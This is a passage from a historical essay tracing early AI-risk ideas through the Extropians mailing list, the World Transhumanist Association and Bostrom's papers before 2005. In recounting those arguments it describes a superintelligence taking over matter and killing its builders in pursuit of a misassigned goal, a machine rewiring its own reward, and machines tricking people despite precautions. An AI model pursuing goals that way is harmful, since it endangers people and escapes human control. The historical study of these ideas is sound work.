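Eric Watt Forste was less worried. In *Thinking about the future*, Forste (1996) argued that a superintelligence would have many projects and that most would go better with human cooperation, so its other aims would outweigh any wish to destroy civilisation. In another message, Forste advised anyone serious about Clemmensen's problem to study the later works of the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek. Forste's argument about cooperation, like Hanson's argument, works only while humans have something to offer. It also doesn't address Clemmensen's case, in which the machine never decides to destroy anyone.

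### Yudkowsky's case for speed

Yudkowsky was writing to the list by November 1996, and he then held nearly the opposite of the position that later made him known. In *Interim purpose* (1996) he forwarded a conversation with Tim Freeman, who thought people should try to reach the Singularity as reliably as possible, not as soon as possible. Yudkowsky replied that the fastest path was also the most likely to succeed, because civilisation might not last. He called superintelligent beings "Powers" and said he was more certain that they would behave ethically than that the sun would come up the next day.

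Some subscribers accused Yudkowsky of worshipping the Singularity and warned that the idea could breed cultishness and passivity. On 2 December he answered that people should create transhumans as soon as possible and leave everything else to them. Later that month a subscriber wondered whether an AI with an IQ of 1600 would lose patience with humans and start Armageddon. In *SI: Unimaginative extrapolations*, Yudkowsky (1996) mocked the idea by quoting a clergyman's measurements of the walls of heaven.

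By September 1998, Yudkowsky had become less certain. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998), he still expected the Powers to be ethical, but no longer thought this ruled out their "taking us apart for spare atoms". He was willing to accept the death of the whole human race, and his commitment stayed much the same whether he put the probabilities at 0 or 90 per cent.

A subscriber who called himself den Otter objected that Yudkowsky had the wrong route to superintelligence. Den Otter wanted transhumanists to raise money for a laboratory that would gradually enhance human minds, rather than start from AI. Yudkowsky replied that enhancement would take at least a decade, that nuclear or nanotechnological war might come first, and that the first enhanced humans would build AIs anyway. He also trusted humans less than he trusted AIs. Den Otter said Yudkowsky was asking which route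 was easier when he should have asked which was safer. He thought the choice depended on how the risk of a worldwide disaster during the extra years of waiting compared with the risk of a superintelligent AI killing everyone.

They resumed the argument in March 1999. Yudkowsky had put humanity's chance of survival at 30 per cent at most, in a passage that den Otter quoted. He thought the most realistic dates were before 2015 for a war fought with nanotechnology, 2020 for a self-improving AI, and 2040 for the first superintelligent human. Den Otter concluded that he should leave for Mars and accept almost any sacrifice to delay the Singularity until he could become a Power himself. He expected every libertarian to agree that life at the mercy of "posthuman Gods" was unacceptable.

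Yudkowsky answered that if Powers that began as AIs were hostile, Powers that began as humans would almost certainly be hostile too, so only the first person to become a Power would survive. He put anyone's chance of being that person at no more than 1 in 100. He concluded that people would do best to build an AI as fast as possible, almost whatever the odds that it would be hostile.

Let *p* be the chance that an AI Power is friendly, and *w* the added chance that a war kills everyone while people wait for human enhancement. On Yudkowsky's premises, building the AI gives a person a chance *p* of surviving, and waiting gives at most (1 − *w*)(*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*)). If *p* is 50 per cent, building the AI is better than waiting once *w* passes about 1 per cent. If *p* is 5 per cent, *w* has to pass about 16 per cent. Yudkowsky expected a war long before 2040, so his conclusion follows.

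But it follows only if nobody can change *p*. Yudkowsky had said in 1998 that a superintelligence would depend far more on outside facts than on how it began, so attempts to control it would fail. His *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) rests on the opposite premise, that the designers' decisions matter. In August 1996, More had made the same point on the list. Yudkowsky could have read it there, but he may not have taken the idea from More.

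### How common the worry was

Four of the six people whose messages in the 1996 thread are described above treated a dangerous AI as a serious possibility. But the thread was about that question, so their views are weak evidence of what other subscribers thought. Den Otter complained in 1998 that many transhumanists could not or would not understand the consequences of a Singularity.

The list's best-organised discussion of superintelligence had a different emphasis. In September 1998 Hanson arranged two weeks of debate on the work of Vernor Vinge, the novelist and mathematician who had popularised the idea of the Singularity. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson said he wanted people to examine the concept critically. In the first post in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), the programmer Hal Finney asks whether humans could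 understand posthumans. Hanson also asked Yudkowsky why he expected AI to improve itself so quickly if he rejected every comparison with earlier kinds of growth. Yudkowsky replied, in essence, that he had designed the AI and was describing how he thought it would work.

Extropians often welcomed rapid technological progress. In an August 1999 message, Yudkowsky described how a global computer network, some open-source AI code and a poorly secured nanotechnology laboratory might bring about the Singularity before anyone had time to panic, a prospect he welcomed. His signature included a statement that he was voting for Libertarians. Max More later wrote the Proactionary Principle to oppose the precautionary principle, the rule that people should hold back a technology until they have good reason to think it safe.

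Danger from AI was a familiar subject on the list, but it probably worried only a minority of subscribers. Those who feared extinction often had nanotechnology or war in mind. Yudkowsky recalled in December 2004 that people on the list had "bugged" him about his belief that superintelligences would inevitably be benevolent. He called the belief a mistake and said he would have made it even without their questions. He may be right, but he had clearly heard the warning years before he issued his own.

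### The five tests

The Extropians do not meet the *self-description* criterion, and no group of the 1990s could. Even the name "Extropian" fit Yudkowsky only loosely. In *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*, a letter promoting nanotechnology, Yudkowsky (1996) described the Extropians as a group whose mailing list he subscribed to, and a line later called them "our happy group". Two days later, he was planning a pamphlet on the Singularity and wanted to keep the word "Extropian" out of it where possible. "We are packaging the idea of the Singularity, not the cult phenomenon," he wrote, in a message that a poster called Twirlip of Greymist quoted.

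The *shared people* test gives the strongest reason to include the Extropians. Yudkowsky, Hanson, Bostrom and Sandberg all wrote to the list and later became prominent in the network. So did Wei Dai, who later wrote for LessWrong and put a copy of the list's archive online.

The Extropians list remained a shared forum for years. Yudkowsky announced the Singularity Institute's plan and its tax status there, and he stayed connected to it after he had his own list. When the computer scientist Bill Hibbard argued with him in June 2006 about a draft paper on AI and existential risk, Hibbard copied the exchange to SL4, the World Transhumanist Association's list and the Extropians' chat list. People with a special interest in superintelligence had already begun to gather elsewhere. Mitchell Porter created a separate list for the subject in September 1998, which den Otter (1998) told subscribers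 about in *Singularity mailing list*.

There is little evidence of *shared money or posts*. More says that he and his co-founder started before Silicon Valley "gave millions to organizations that grew out of our movement", so the Extropy Institute was not built with the money that later supported the network. Yudkowsky's message about his institute's tax status was at most an appeal to subscribers for donations, not evidence of a grant from the body that ran the list.

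The record on *shared ideas* is mixed. The runaway self-improvement that Bostrom and Clemmensen described became one of the network's central arguments, and Hanson was still disputing it with Yudkowsky in 2008. Clemmensen's point about side effects also became a standard part of the case for AI risk. But most Extropians who wrote about the Singularity seem to have wanted it soon, and Yudkowsky was among the keenest in the 1990s.

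### Who counts as a member

The shared-forum test is hard to apply to a large forum. Published lists of the Extropians' members include the inventor Ray Kurzweil, Marvin Minsky, who helped found AI research, and Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks. If subscribing to the mailing list made Yudkowsky an insider, it made them insiders too, along with some 2,000 people who wrote to it and an unknown number who only read it.

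Hanson's 1998 debate shows how broad such a rule could be. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge, and 13 did. Those invited included Yudkowsky, Bostrom, More and Sandberg, but also Minsky, the physicist Freeman Dyson and I. J. Good. Counting everyone invited would place Good in the network 33 years after he described the intelligence explosion.

Frequent posting is a stricter threshold. It excludes people who only let their names be used and can include den Otter and Clemmensen, whom a history built around famous people would miss. But any minimum number of messages is arbitrary, and a person can learn from a list without writing to it. In December 1996, Yudkowsky told subscribers that he planned to stop posting soon but keep reading. Anyone counting messages would have concluded that he had left.

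Requiring lasting collaboration leaves a much smaller group. Hanson and Yudkowsky shared a blog from 2006. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2011) together, and the Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Final Report* shows Bostrom and Sandberg as colleagues. Kurzweil also qualifies, because he helped Yudkowsky and Peter Thiel start the Singularity Summit in 2006. No collaboration described here qualifies Assange or Minsky. This threshold relies on hindsight, so it selects the subscribers who mattered later and can miss someone who learned the argument in 1996 but never worked with any of them.

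Collaboration is therefore the better test of who belonged to the network and of whether someone's judgement was independent. To decide whether someone reached the idea independently, a historian needs evidence of exposure to it. A single reply in a thread about dangerous AI is better evidence of exposure than a hundred messages about cryonics. Bostrom and Hanson meet the standards for both collaboration and exposure, while Clemmensen meets only the standard for exposure.

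### What former list members now claim and believe

In his comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter, More wrote that "most of current transhumanism grew from the extropians", and named Bostrom and Yudkowsky among the participants. He was answering a suggestion that the group had disbanded without directly accomplishing much, and he credited Extropians with, among other things, creating Bitcoin and developing neural networks. Researchers were building neural networks decades before *Extropy* appeared, and nobody has established who created Bitcoin. The archive does confirm that Bostrom and Yudkowsky took part. But More was describing the origins of transhumanism, and he makes no claim about where concern over AI began.

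Four former regulars met online on 9 January 2026 to debate the future of AI: More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and Natasha Vita-More, a designer and transhumanist writer. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose writer places himself in the "hardline pro-AI camp", reports that they disagreed radically. Yudkowsky argued that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, because its makers cannot see how such systems work. He proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that refused to comply. More stressed the danger of going without AI, because everyone alive is dying of old age and AI might help. Yudkowsky demanded near-perfect safety, while other participants defended using several layers of imperfect safeguards.

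Much of this had appeared on the list in the 1990s. According to Mindplex, the discussion included the case for trading with AIs rather than enslaving them, which Hanson had argued in 1996, and the case for enhancing human brains, which den Otter had argued in 1998. Yudkowsky remained sceptical of enhancement. He and More had nearly swapped positions since 1996, when More was asking researchers to consider what values they built into the machines and Yudkowsky was sure that the machines would be good.

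The disagreement matters when counting independent warnings. Barnett's test was predictability, and nobody could predict what these four think about AI from their membership of the same list, so membership did not simply determine their conclusions. But they did get many of the same arguments from the list. Sandberg and Yudkowsky each said in the debate that he might have originated the "paperclip maximizer", an imagined AI that destroys humanity to use the atoms for paperclips, but after some 25 years neither could be sure.

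### The Extropians under each boundary

The label boundary puts the Extropians outside the network, because they dissolved their institute before anyone used the network's names. Bostrom, Clemmensen and More then count as sources separate from Yudkowsky's LessWrong posts, although Yudkowsky was on the Extropians' list within three months of the 1996 thread. This is the least accurate of the four results.

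The organisational boundary splits the Extropians' history in two. The Extropy Institute falls within the boundary from 2000 to 2006, because its mailing list was one of the places where the Singularity Institute announced its plans and sought support. The list's messages from 1996 to 1999 fall outside it, because the Singularity Institute did not yet exist. The rule is clear, but it separates what Yudkowsky read on the list from what he wrote there a few years later.

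The transhumanist boundary includes the Extropians from 1988, and all their warnings count as one origin. That is reasonable for Yudkowsky, who encountered the worry on the list before he shared it. It may be too strict for Clemmensen and More, who already held their views when they wrote in 1996, because the thread does not show where they got them.

If the boundary is drawn by influence, each subscriber qualifies only through the influence of their arguments. Clemmensen qualifies because Bostrom credited him with the idea of runaway self-improvement when using it against Hanson. Hanson also qualifies, because the network spent years answering his objections. Minsky or Good could qualify for work that later writers used, whether or not either of them ever read the list.

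## The World Transhumanist Association

In February 1998 Nick Bostrom, then a doctoral student at the London School of Economics, told the Extropians' list that he was helping to start a new organisation. The World Transhumanist Association aimed at "turning transhumanism into a mainstream academic discipline", according to the mission statement in Bostrom's *Announcement* (1998). It planned to publish a journal, hold conferences, and inform the public about the risks of new technologies as well as their benefits. His co-founder was David Pearce, a philosopher who wanted to use biotechnology to abolish suffering in humans and animals.

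### Leaving the libertarians

Bostrom gave the academic motive in his announcement but did not mention politics, perhaps because he was recruiting from the Extropians themselves. Gleiberman (2023) gives the political motive in *Effective Altruism*, a working paper critical of that movement. She argues that the Extropians' libertarianism had become a liability for transhumanists who wanted philosophers and policymakers to take them seriously, and that Bostrom, Pearce and the sociologist James Hughes created new organisations to distance themselves from it.

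Bostrom's later writing supports her. In version 2.1 of the association's Transhumanist FAQ, Bostrom (2003) described the association as serving transhumanists "across the political spectrum". He suggested progressive taxation and publicly funded services, including genetic enhancement, if enhancement widened inequality. These proposals are hard to reconcile with the Extropians' trust in markets.

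The break was not complete, though. Humanity+, as the association is now called, credits its founding statement, *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998), to 22 people, including the Extropy Institute's founders, Max More and Tom Morrow, and Yudkowsky's opponent den Otter.

The association was small at first. In *WTA Update 2* (1998), Bostrom and Pearce reported 275 members in October, up from 120 in late May. A Dutch group had hosted a conference, and a volunteer was setting up a network to deal with the media. The founders encouraged academics to mention the word "transhumanism" to colleagues over coffee. In 2001 the association adopted a constitution under which its members elected the board. By 2003 Bostrom was its chair and Hughes its secretary.

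### Danger in the founding texts

The Declaration began as a set of principles that members drafted by email. In the version that Bostrom (1998) posted as *Transhumanist Principles 2.1* on 27 March, the first point lists features of the human condition that technology might change, including ageing, suffering and the limits of "human and artificial intellects", so AI appears as something to improve. The second calls for serious effort to understand these developments and their long-term consequences. Twelve days later, in *Transhumanist Declaration* (1998), Bostrom announced a version that would "have to do for now". The 2009 text goes further, listing the misuse of technologies and existential risks among its concerns, according to a summary on a Christian transhumanist website that is also headed *Transhumanist Declaration*.

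The FAQ is better evidence about AI because its authors had to answer direct questions. In July 1998 Bostrom circulated a list of questions for subscribers to answer. He noted in *FAQ: General questions* (1998) that Michael Nielsen had suggested the ones about dangers and superintelligence. *FAQ: superintelligence* (1998), a draft answer Bostrom posted on 4 August, defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. It called superintelligence the last invention humans would ever need to make, an idea I. J. Good had published in 1965. Bostrom wrote that the "big question" was how to make such machines more likely to benefit humans than to harm them. He thought computer scientists would need help answering it from philosophers, economists, military strategists and legislators, among others.

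The draft does not explain how a superintelligence might do harm, though Bostrom had given several explanations on the Extropians' list two years earlier. He may have thought they did not belong in an introduction.

Bostrom announced the finished FAQ in February 1999. It was more than 15,000 words long and had at least 50 contributors. In *The FAQ is completed!* (1999), he wrote that some objections to transhumanism rested on misunderstandings but others concerned real problems. He said transhumanists should accept the second kind and incorporate them into their thinking, which would leave "one vulnerable spot less in future encounters".

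By version 2.1, published in October 2003, the FAQ described the danger in detail. Bostrom wrote that existing AI systems and their near-term successors posed no threat to human existence, but that a superintelligence could cause human extinction if its designers carelessly or maliciously gave it goals "amounting to indifference or hostility to human welfare". He argued that a machine that faithfully served one person or a small group would also be an existential disaster, because nearly everyone else would permanently lose the benefits of the future. He thought it unduly optimistic to put the risk of existential disaster from all causes below 20 per cent.

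He proposed two safeguards for AI. The builders should give the machine a clear structure of goals with friendliness to humans at the top, and they should have to make a strong case that launching it would be safer than the alternatives. He referred readers to Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* for the first. He did not want a general ban on dangerous technologies, because only the most scrupulous groups would obey it. He preferred "differential technological development", slowing harmful technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. He therefore wanted superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, since it could help control nanotechnology but not the other way round. In his plan for the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky had given much the same reason for hurrying.

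These passages are a small part of the document. Of its 36 questions, three are directly about catastrophic risk or about posthumans and machines that might threaten ordinary people. The others cover topics such as cryonics, overpopulation, religion, art, and whether eternal life would be boring. In one answer Bostrom also argues for speed. He says that about 150,000 people die every day, so delaying life-extending technology by a week would mean about a million more deaths. He does not apply this argument to every technology, but a reader could finish the FAQ more worried about delay than about AI.

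### The journal

The association needed a journal to gain academic respectability. By October 1998 its *Journal of Transhumanism* had published its second paper, in which Robin Hanson asked what it would take for economic growth to become explosive. Hal Finney, who had taken part in Hanson's debate on the Singularity a few weeks earlier, had joined the editorial board. The October update shows that the journal was already running in 1998, although the 2003 FAQ dates its first publication to 1999. It was later renamed the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*.

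The association's journal covered a wide range of subjects. In April 2005 it published Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), which begins with prehistoric burials and the ancient wish to escape human limits. Three years earlier it had published the article in which he defined existential risk, a term that became central to the later network. Unlike *Extropy* and the mailing lists, the journal was peer-reviewed, and Bostrom cited his existential risk article in the FAQ as further reading on the dangers.

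### Hughes and the politics of safety

In 2002 Hughes set out a political strategy for the movement. Gleiberman, who quotes from it, reports that Hughes wanted transhumanists to reject their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and accept that governments must act to make the new technologies safe, effective and fairly distributed. In Hughes's view, safety and fair access would win the public support that libertarians could not. The FAQ calls this outlook "democratic transhumanism". Its supporters defended people's right to use technology to go beyond the body's limits, but also wanted equality and solidarity to extend into economic life.

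Gleiberman sees the emphasis on safety as part of a campaign to make transhumanism acceptable. She calls one of the campaign's methods "inoculation", by which she means admitting a project's faults early to protect it from attack. Bostrom's remark about leaving one less vulnerable spot is good evidence that he saw this advantage three years before Hughes's essay. But the tactic can't fully explain the emphasis on safety, because Bostrom had already warned the Extropians of the danger in 1996, and they needed no reassurance about transhumanism. He could believe in the danger and also see that admitting it was useful.

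Hughes and Bostrom founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies in 2004, a think tank for the policy questions raised by human enhancement and other new technologies. Hughes directed it, which gave him a base for his politics outside the association. The association later took the name Humanity+, and its board adopted the revised Declaration under that name in March 2009, a month after Yudkowsky opened LessWrong. Humanity+ and LessWrong remained separate, each with its own leaders and activities.

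### The five tests

The association fails the *self-description* criterion, as the Extropians did, because its members called themselves transhumanists. In the 2003 FAQ, Bostrom listed seven currents within transhumanism, including "Singularitarianism", for which he cited Yudkowsky. This placed Yudkowsky, who later founded LessWrong, in a branch of the transhumanist movement, so asking whether the association was part of Yudkowsky's network would have seemed backwards.

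*Shared people* is again the strongest test. Bostrom and his later Oxford colleague Anders Sandberg helped write the Declaration and the FAQ. Hanson, Yudkowsky and Yudkowsky's later co-founder Brian Atkins contributed to the first FAQ, and Yudkowsky helped edit all of version 2.0. But these are only five of nearly a hundred contributors, and the association's membership was larger still.

Many people joined the association for reasons that had little to do with AI. One former member, writing for Gizmodo, recalls that as a new Buddhist he was drawn by the hope of relieving suffering from disease and ageing. He also saw the potential for "tremendous harm" and joined partly to steer transhumanism away from a dystopia like *Brave New World*.

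The association also passes the *shared forum* test. Its founders announced it and drafted the FAQ on the Extropians' list, and Hibbard's 2006 argument with Yudkowsky appeared on several lists, including the association's own. But the ties were loose, and someone who read only about longevity could have missed every message on superintelligence.

There is little evidence of shared money or posts. Membership was free at the start, and volunteers built the website and wrote the FAQ. Yudkowsky, who worked for the Singularity Institute, contributed editing, but this was neither a grant nor an appointment. Bostrom chaired the association and founded the Oxford institute in 2005, but his chairmanship is only a personal link between the two.

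Shared ideas are easier to find in the FAQ than elsewhere in the association's work. By 2003 Bostrom and Yudkowsky were using the same vocabulary of friendly goals. Bostrom also argued that joining the transhumanist project might be the most efficient way to improve the world, because the stakes were enormous and so few people were working on it that one more could make a difference. Effective altruists later used similar reasoning to choose causes, and Bostrom's later work provides a link that the resemblance alone would not establish. Pearce's plan to end animal suffering by rewriting animals' genomes had much less to do with the institute's subject.

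### Is Hughes inside?

Hughes is hard to classify because he passes some of these tests but belongs to a different political tradition. He was an officer of the association, commented on version 2.0 of the FAQ and founded a think tank with Bostrom. A historian who defines the network by personal ties would have to include him. But he wanted elected governments to regulate technology and share out its benefits, and he did not become a rationalist or an effective altruist. He later rejected critics' thesis that transhumanism and effective altruism are parts of one ideology.

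Hughes had met the argument about superintelligence by October 2003, since Bostrom thanks him for comments on a document that contains it, so nothing he wrote about AI after that date can count as an independent origin. His 2002 strategy is earlier, but the passages Gleiberman quotes from it are about transhumanist technologies in general, so it is weak evidence that he had come to worry about AI on his own.

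Hughes probably heard the argument from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but his opinion of it still deserves some weight of its own. The association's members controlled his post there, not the Singularity Institute or its donors, and his politics gave him his own reasons for assessing the two men's claims. On Barnett's test of predictability, nobody who knew their views could have predicted what he would conclude about regulation.

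### Whether one founder is enough

Apart from the people who worked on the FAQ, the main link between the association and the later network is Bostrom. The case for including the association on the basis of that link is that he announced it, edited its main text and chaired it. He took the concepts he developed there, including existential risk and differential technological development, to Oxford, and they became part of the network's ordinary vocabulary. If the Oxford institute counts as part of the network, it seems arbitrary to exclude the organisation whose journal first published the institute's central term, existential risk.

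The same rule would bring in too much else, because people who found several organisations often do so for different purposes. Jaan Tallinn, a donor to the Singularity Institute, co-founded Skype, but nobody thinks this makes Skype or its engineers part of the network. Pearce also co-founded the association, and a rule based on founders could just as easily make it part of his campaign against suffering.

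Unlike Skype, the association published on AI risk. If that difference matters, a shared founder counts only when he carried the relevant ideas from one body to the other, as shown by particular texts. The 2003 FAQ belongs with the Singularity Institute's publications because Bostrom wrote it, Yudkowsky edited it, and it cites Yudkowsky's work on the same point. For counting warnings, a shared founder is enough to connect the documents he wrote, but not to make an insider of every member, such as one who joined to campaign for longer lives.

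### Where each boundary places the association

A historian who uses the label boundary leaves the association out of the network, since its members organised as transhumanists and their main texts on AI appeared years before LessWrong. This is right for Hughes and most of the members, but it wrongly treats the 2003 FAQ as independent of Yudkowsky, who went over every page. In the hypothetical case where each independent warning triples the odds, counting the FAQ and *Creating Friendly AI* separately would multiply the odds by nine instead of three.

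The organisational boundary includes the association from 2000 because of a shared forum and Yudkowsky's work on the FAQ. It excludes the August 1998 draft because that draft predates the Singularity Institute. The rule handles the later FAQ well, but it also includes Hughes and hundreds of others because of ties they may hardly have noticed.

The transhumanist boundary was designed to cover organizations like the World Transhumanist Association, and it includes the association from its founding. It also groups the association's warnings with the Extropians'. This is fair for the FAQ, because Bostrom drafted its answers on the Extropians' mailing list, where he had already argued the same point. As with Clemmensen, the boundary may be too strict for a member who had worried about machines before joining.

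If influence is the test for what belongs in the network's history, only part of the association's work belongs. Bostrom's definition of existential risk does, as does the part of the FAQ that draws on Yudkowsky. Hughes belongs only to the extent that the network took up his advice about safety, and Bostrom was already giving similar advice in 1999.

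## Bostrom's papers before 2005

While he was building the World Transhumanist Association, Bostrom was writing academic papers on superintelligence and human extinction. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) trace the start of existential risk studies to one of these papers. Whether the field began inside the network or in academic philosophy therefore depends partly on which of the two the papers belong to.

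### How a text can belong to a network

Most of the five tests fit papers badly because they depend on what people do, such as writing to the network's mailing lists, taking its salaries or calling themselves by its name. But a paper's author, place of publication and sources each suggest a rule for deciding whether it belongs to the network.

A paper is inside the network under the *author rule* if its author was inside when he wrote it, under the *venue rule* if one of the network's own journals or websites published it, and under the *source rule* if its argument came from the network's people or texts.

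### The papers of 1997 and 1998

The earliest paper is also the most openly transhumanist. In *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997), Bostrom urged philosophers to take up forecasting because technology was raising questions that no single science could answer. He closed by recommending transhumanism and inviting readers to join a transhumanist association. He wrote the paper at the London School of Economics, and it later appeared in the journal *Coloquia Manilana*. He revised it in October 1997 and again in September 1998, so some of the text may date from after 1997.

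Bostrom thought there was a better than even chance that superintelligence would arrive within 40 years, and he proposed a new branch of philosophy to study it. Much of his discussion is a list of questions, including whether the builders could program such a machine to be good, whether it could trick people into serving its aims despite strict precautions, and whether one superintelligence could control another.

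Bostrom looked most closely at what could motivate an "autopotent" machine, his term for one that fully understands itself and can rewrite any part of itself. If its builders rewarded it with pleasure for solving a physics problem, and pleasure was its ultimate goal, it would ignore the problem and switch the pleasure on directly, as strongly and for as long as it liked. Bostrom concluded that rewards alone could not keep such a machine working, and that its builders would have to make the solution itself the ultimate goal. The machine would then have no reason to tamper with its own feelings, because neither pleasure nor a false belief that it had finished would solve the problem.

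Bostrom offered this as a way to make such a machine work at all. In that passage, he did not consider what the machine might do to everyone else while looking for the solution.

He thanked 23 people, but not Yudkowsky. They included Hanson, Sandberg, Pearce, Wei Dai and Hal Finney from the transhumanist circle, and the academic philosophers Derek Parfit, Nancy Cartwright and John Leslie.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, published in the *International Journal of Futures Studies*, Bostrom (1998) argued that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century. In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, he summarized the reasoning. Estimates of the brain's processing capacity suggested that computers would match it within a few decades, and neuroscience could show programmers how the brain's networks worked. He relied for the estimates on the roboticist Hans Moravec,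 who had published one of them in the association's journal.

This paper adds little to a count of warnings because it makes a forecast, though an early date would make any danger more urgent. Bostrom added postscripts to the online text until March 2008, so not all of it is evidence of what he thought in 1998.

### John Leslie and the doomsday argument

The first example in *Predictions from Philosophy?* is the "doomsday argument", which came from academic science and philosophy rather than transhumanism. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter devised it, and Leslie defended it at length in *The End of the World* (1996), a study of the science and ethics of human extinction.

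Bostrom explained the doomsday argument with two urns, one holding ten numbered balls and the other a million. Someone draws a ball from one urn without knowing which urn it is, and the ball is number 7. If the two urns were equally likely beforehand, the chance that it is the urn with ten balls is 99.999 per cent.

Leslie asks people to treat their own place in the order of human births as a draw of this kind. About 60 billion people had been born before Bostrom's readers. Beard and Torres compare a future in which 200 billion people ever live with one in which 100 trillion do. The second total is 500 times larger, so any given early rank is 500 times less likely in that future. Someone who thought the two futures equally likely should become 99.8 per cent confident of the shorter one, and even someone who gave the shorter one only a 1 per cent chance should raise that to about 83 per cent.

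Most people who encounter the argument reject it, though they disagree about what is wrong with it. Bostrom had once thought it flawed, but by 1997 he was no longer certain. By 2002 he believed that it might be sound in theory but did not apply to humanity's actual situation. The argument also provides no information about what will cause the extinction, so it is not a warning about AI.

Leslie's larger contribution was a philosopher's book on human extinction. Bostrom's *Existential Risks*, the paper from which Beard and Torres date the field, cites that book six times. Bostrom uses it for the world's plutonium stocks, the likelihood of nuclear war, past mass extinctions, the ethics of extinction and the doomsday argument. None of his specific borrowings from Leslie concerns machines. In a footnote he calls the book "excellent" and refers readers to its first two chapters for fuller accounts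 of several disasters. He also thanked Leslie for comments. Beard and Torres name Leslie and the astronomer Martin Rees as the most notable of the field's other founders, and they say both Leslie and Bostrom sorted disasters by their causes.

### A machine with a mathematical problem

*Existential Risks* began as a talk Bostrom gave at a Foresight Institute gathering in April 2001. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he offered the institute an expanded version and suggested that it might become one of the institute's white papers. The paper appeared in the association's journal in 2002, while Bostrom was at Yale.

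Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable, while a genocide is local but terminal for its victims. An existential risk is both global and terminal. Besides death, "terminal" covers futures in which people survive but can never develop further, and those in which an advanced civilisation achieves only a small part of what was possible.

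Bostrom roughly ranked the most likely causes of sudden extinction and put badly programmed superintelligence fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living. He thought it would be misguided to put the total risk of existential disaster below 25 per cent.

He described the danger from a badly programmed machine in a few sentences. Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

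1. People build a machine far more intelligent than themselves, and its intelligence gives it the power to carry out its decisions.
2. They ask it to solve a mathematical problem. They want the answer as a means to other things, and they would give it up to save a life.
3. By mistake they make the answer the machine's highest goal, so the machine values everything else only as a means to it. In Bostrom's terms, they have turned a subgoal into a "supergoal".
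4. More computing power makes a solution quicker or more certain, and the machine can build computers out of any matter it can reach.
5. Nothing in its goals gives weight to human life, so it turns the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked.

The machine kills people without wishing to hurt them, like the indifferent machine that Clemmensen had described to the Extropians in 1996 and unlike the hostile one that Bostrom and Hanson had argued about. The example also, in effect, reverses Bostrom's argument in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, where a fixed external goal kept an autopotent machine at its work. In the new example, the machine kills people because it pursues such a goal.

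Hanson could reject the first step, because it requires one machine to get far ahead of everyone else. Bostrom himself introduced it with the word "assuming". The fourth step works only if the problem is extremely hard or the machine keeps looking for ways to become more certain of its answer. Otherwise, a machine that could find the answer on a desktop computer would have little need for Jupiter's matter.

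The passage on autopotent machines suggests a reply to a more common doubt, which is that such an intelligent machine would realise that nobody wanted this. If the machine's ultimate goal is the solution, knowing what its builders meant gives it no reason to adopt a different goal.

### Where the paper's sources came from

*Existential Risks* has 104 references and names 19 people in its acknowledgements. The table sorts both the references and the acknowledgements by the circle each person belonged to, so an article by Hanson in an academic journal counts as the work of a mailing-list contact.

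| Circle | References | People thanked |
|---|---|---|
| Academic philosophy and science | 46 | 5 |
| Transhumanists, mailing-list contacts and nanotechnology writers | 30 | 6 |
| Bostrom himself | 15 | – |
| Others, including journalists, novelists and government bodies | 13 | 8 |
| Total | 104 | 19 |

The five academics he thanked are Leslie, the philosophers Peter Singer and Keith DeRose, the physicist Ken Olum and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković. The second group is Hanson, Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute, Robert Freitas, Mark Gubrud, Mike Treder and Amara Angelica. The other eight are the computer scientist Bill Joy, who had published a famous warning about new technologies in 2000, and seven less prominent people, some of whom may belong in the first two groups.

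A historian who regarded nanotechnology as a separate field would also move 14 of the 30 references out of the second row, because they are by nanotechnology writers or the Foresight Institute. Of the remaining 16, eight are by Hanson, alone or with others, and three are by Moravec. The other five are by Yudkowsky, Vinge, Kurzweil, Alexander Chislenko and Robert Ettinger, an early advocate of cryonics.

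Overall, the paper cites more academic works than transhumanist ones, but its passage on badly programmed superintelligence cites none from the academic row. The eight works cited there are three by Moravec, one each by Vinge, Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and the 1998 debate on the Singularity that Hanson organised. The two academic works on robots taking over appear only in a footnote, where Bostrom dismisses a war between humans and robots of roughly human ability as extremely unlikely. Thirteen of the 46 academic works come from a single discussion of how people misjudge risks in general.

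### Was Bostrom echoing Yudkowsky?

Beard and Torres describe Bostrom as "echoing ideas from Yudkowsky" in the passage about the mathematical problem, and Bostrom's citations partly support this. Directly after the example, he refers readers to Yudkowsky's *Friendly AI 0.9* (2001), an early version of *Creating Friendly AI*, for "further analysis of this". He cites nobody else on the confusion of subgoals with supergoals. He cites *Friendly AI 0.9* again in an appendix, where he suggests that a friendly superintelligence could coordinate a future civilisation and so prevent competition from destroying what people value.

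Bostrom argued in 1996 that a superintelligence might wipe out humanity, years before Yudkowsky issued any such warning, so he cannot have learned the idea from Yudkowsky. By September 1998, Bostrom was also asking whether builders could give a machine good motives, and he had already used the example of a machine whose highest goal was to solve a problem.

"Echoing" is therefore a fair description of the explanation of how the programming goes wrong, but it is misleading about the danger itself. A reference to further analysis also doesn't settle who first thought of the mathematical problem. In a count of warnings, the 2002 passage and *Creating Friendly AI* should not be treated as two independent origins. Bostrom's claim to an earlier independent origin rests on his 1996 messages.

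### Two papers of 2003

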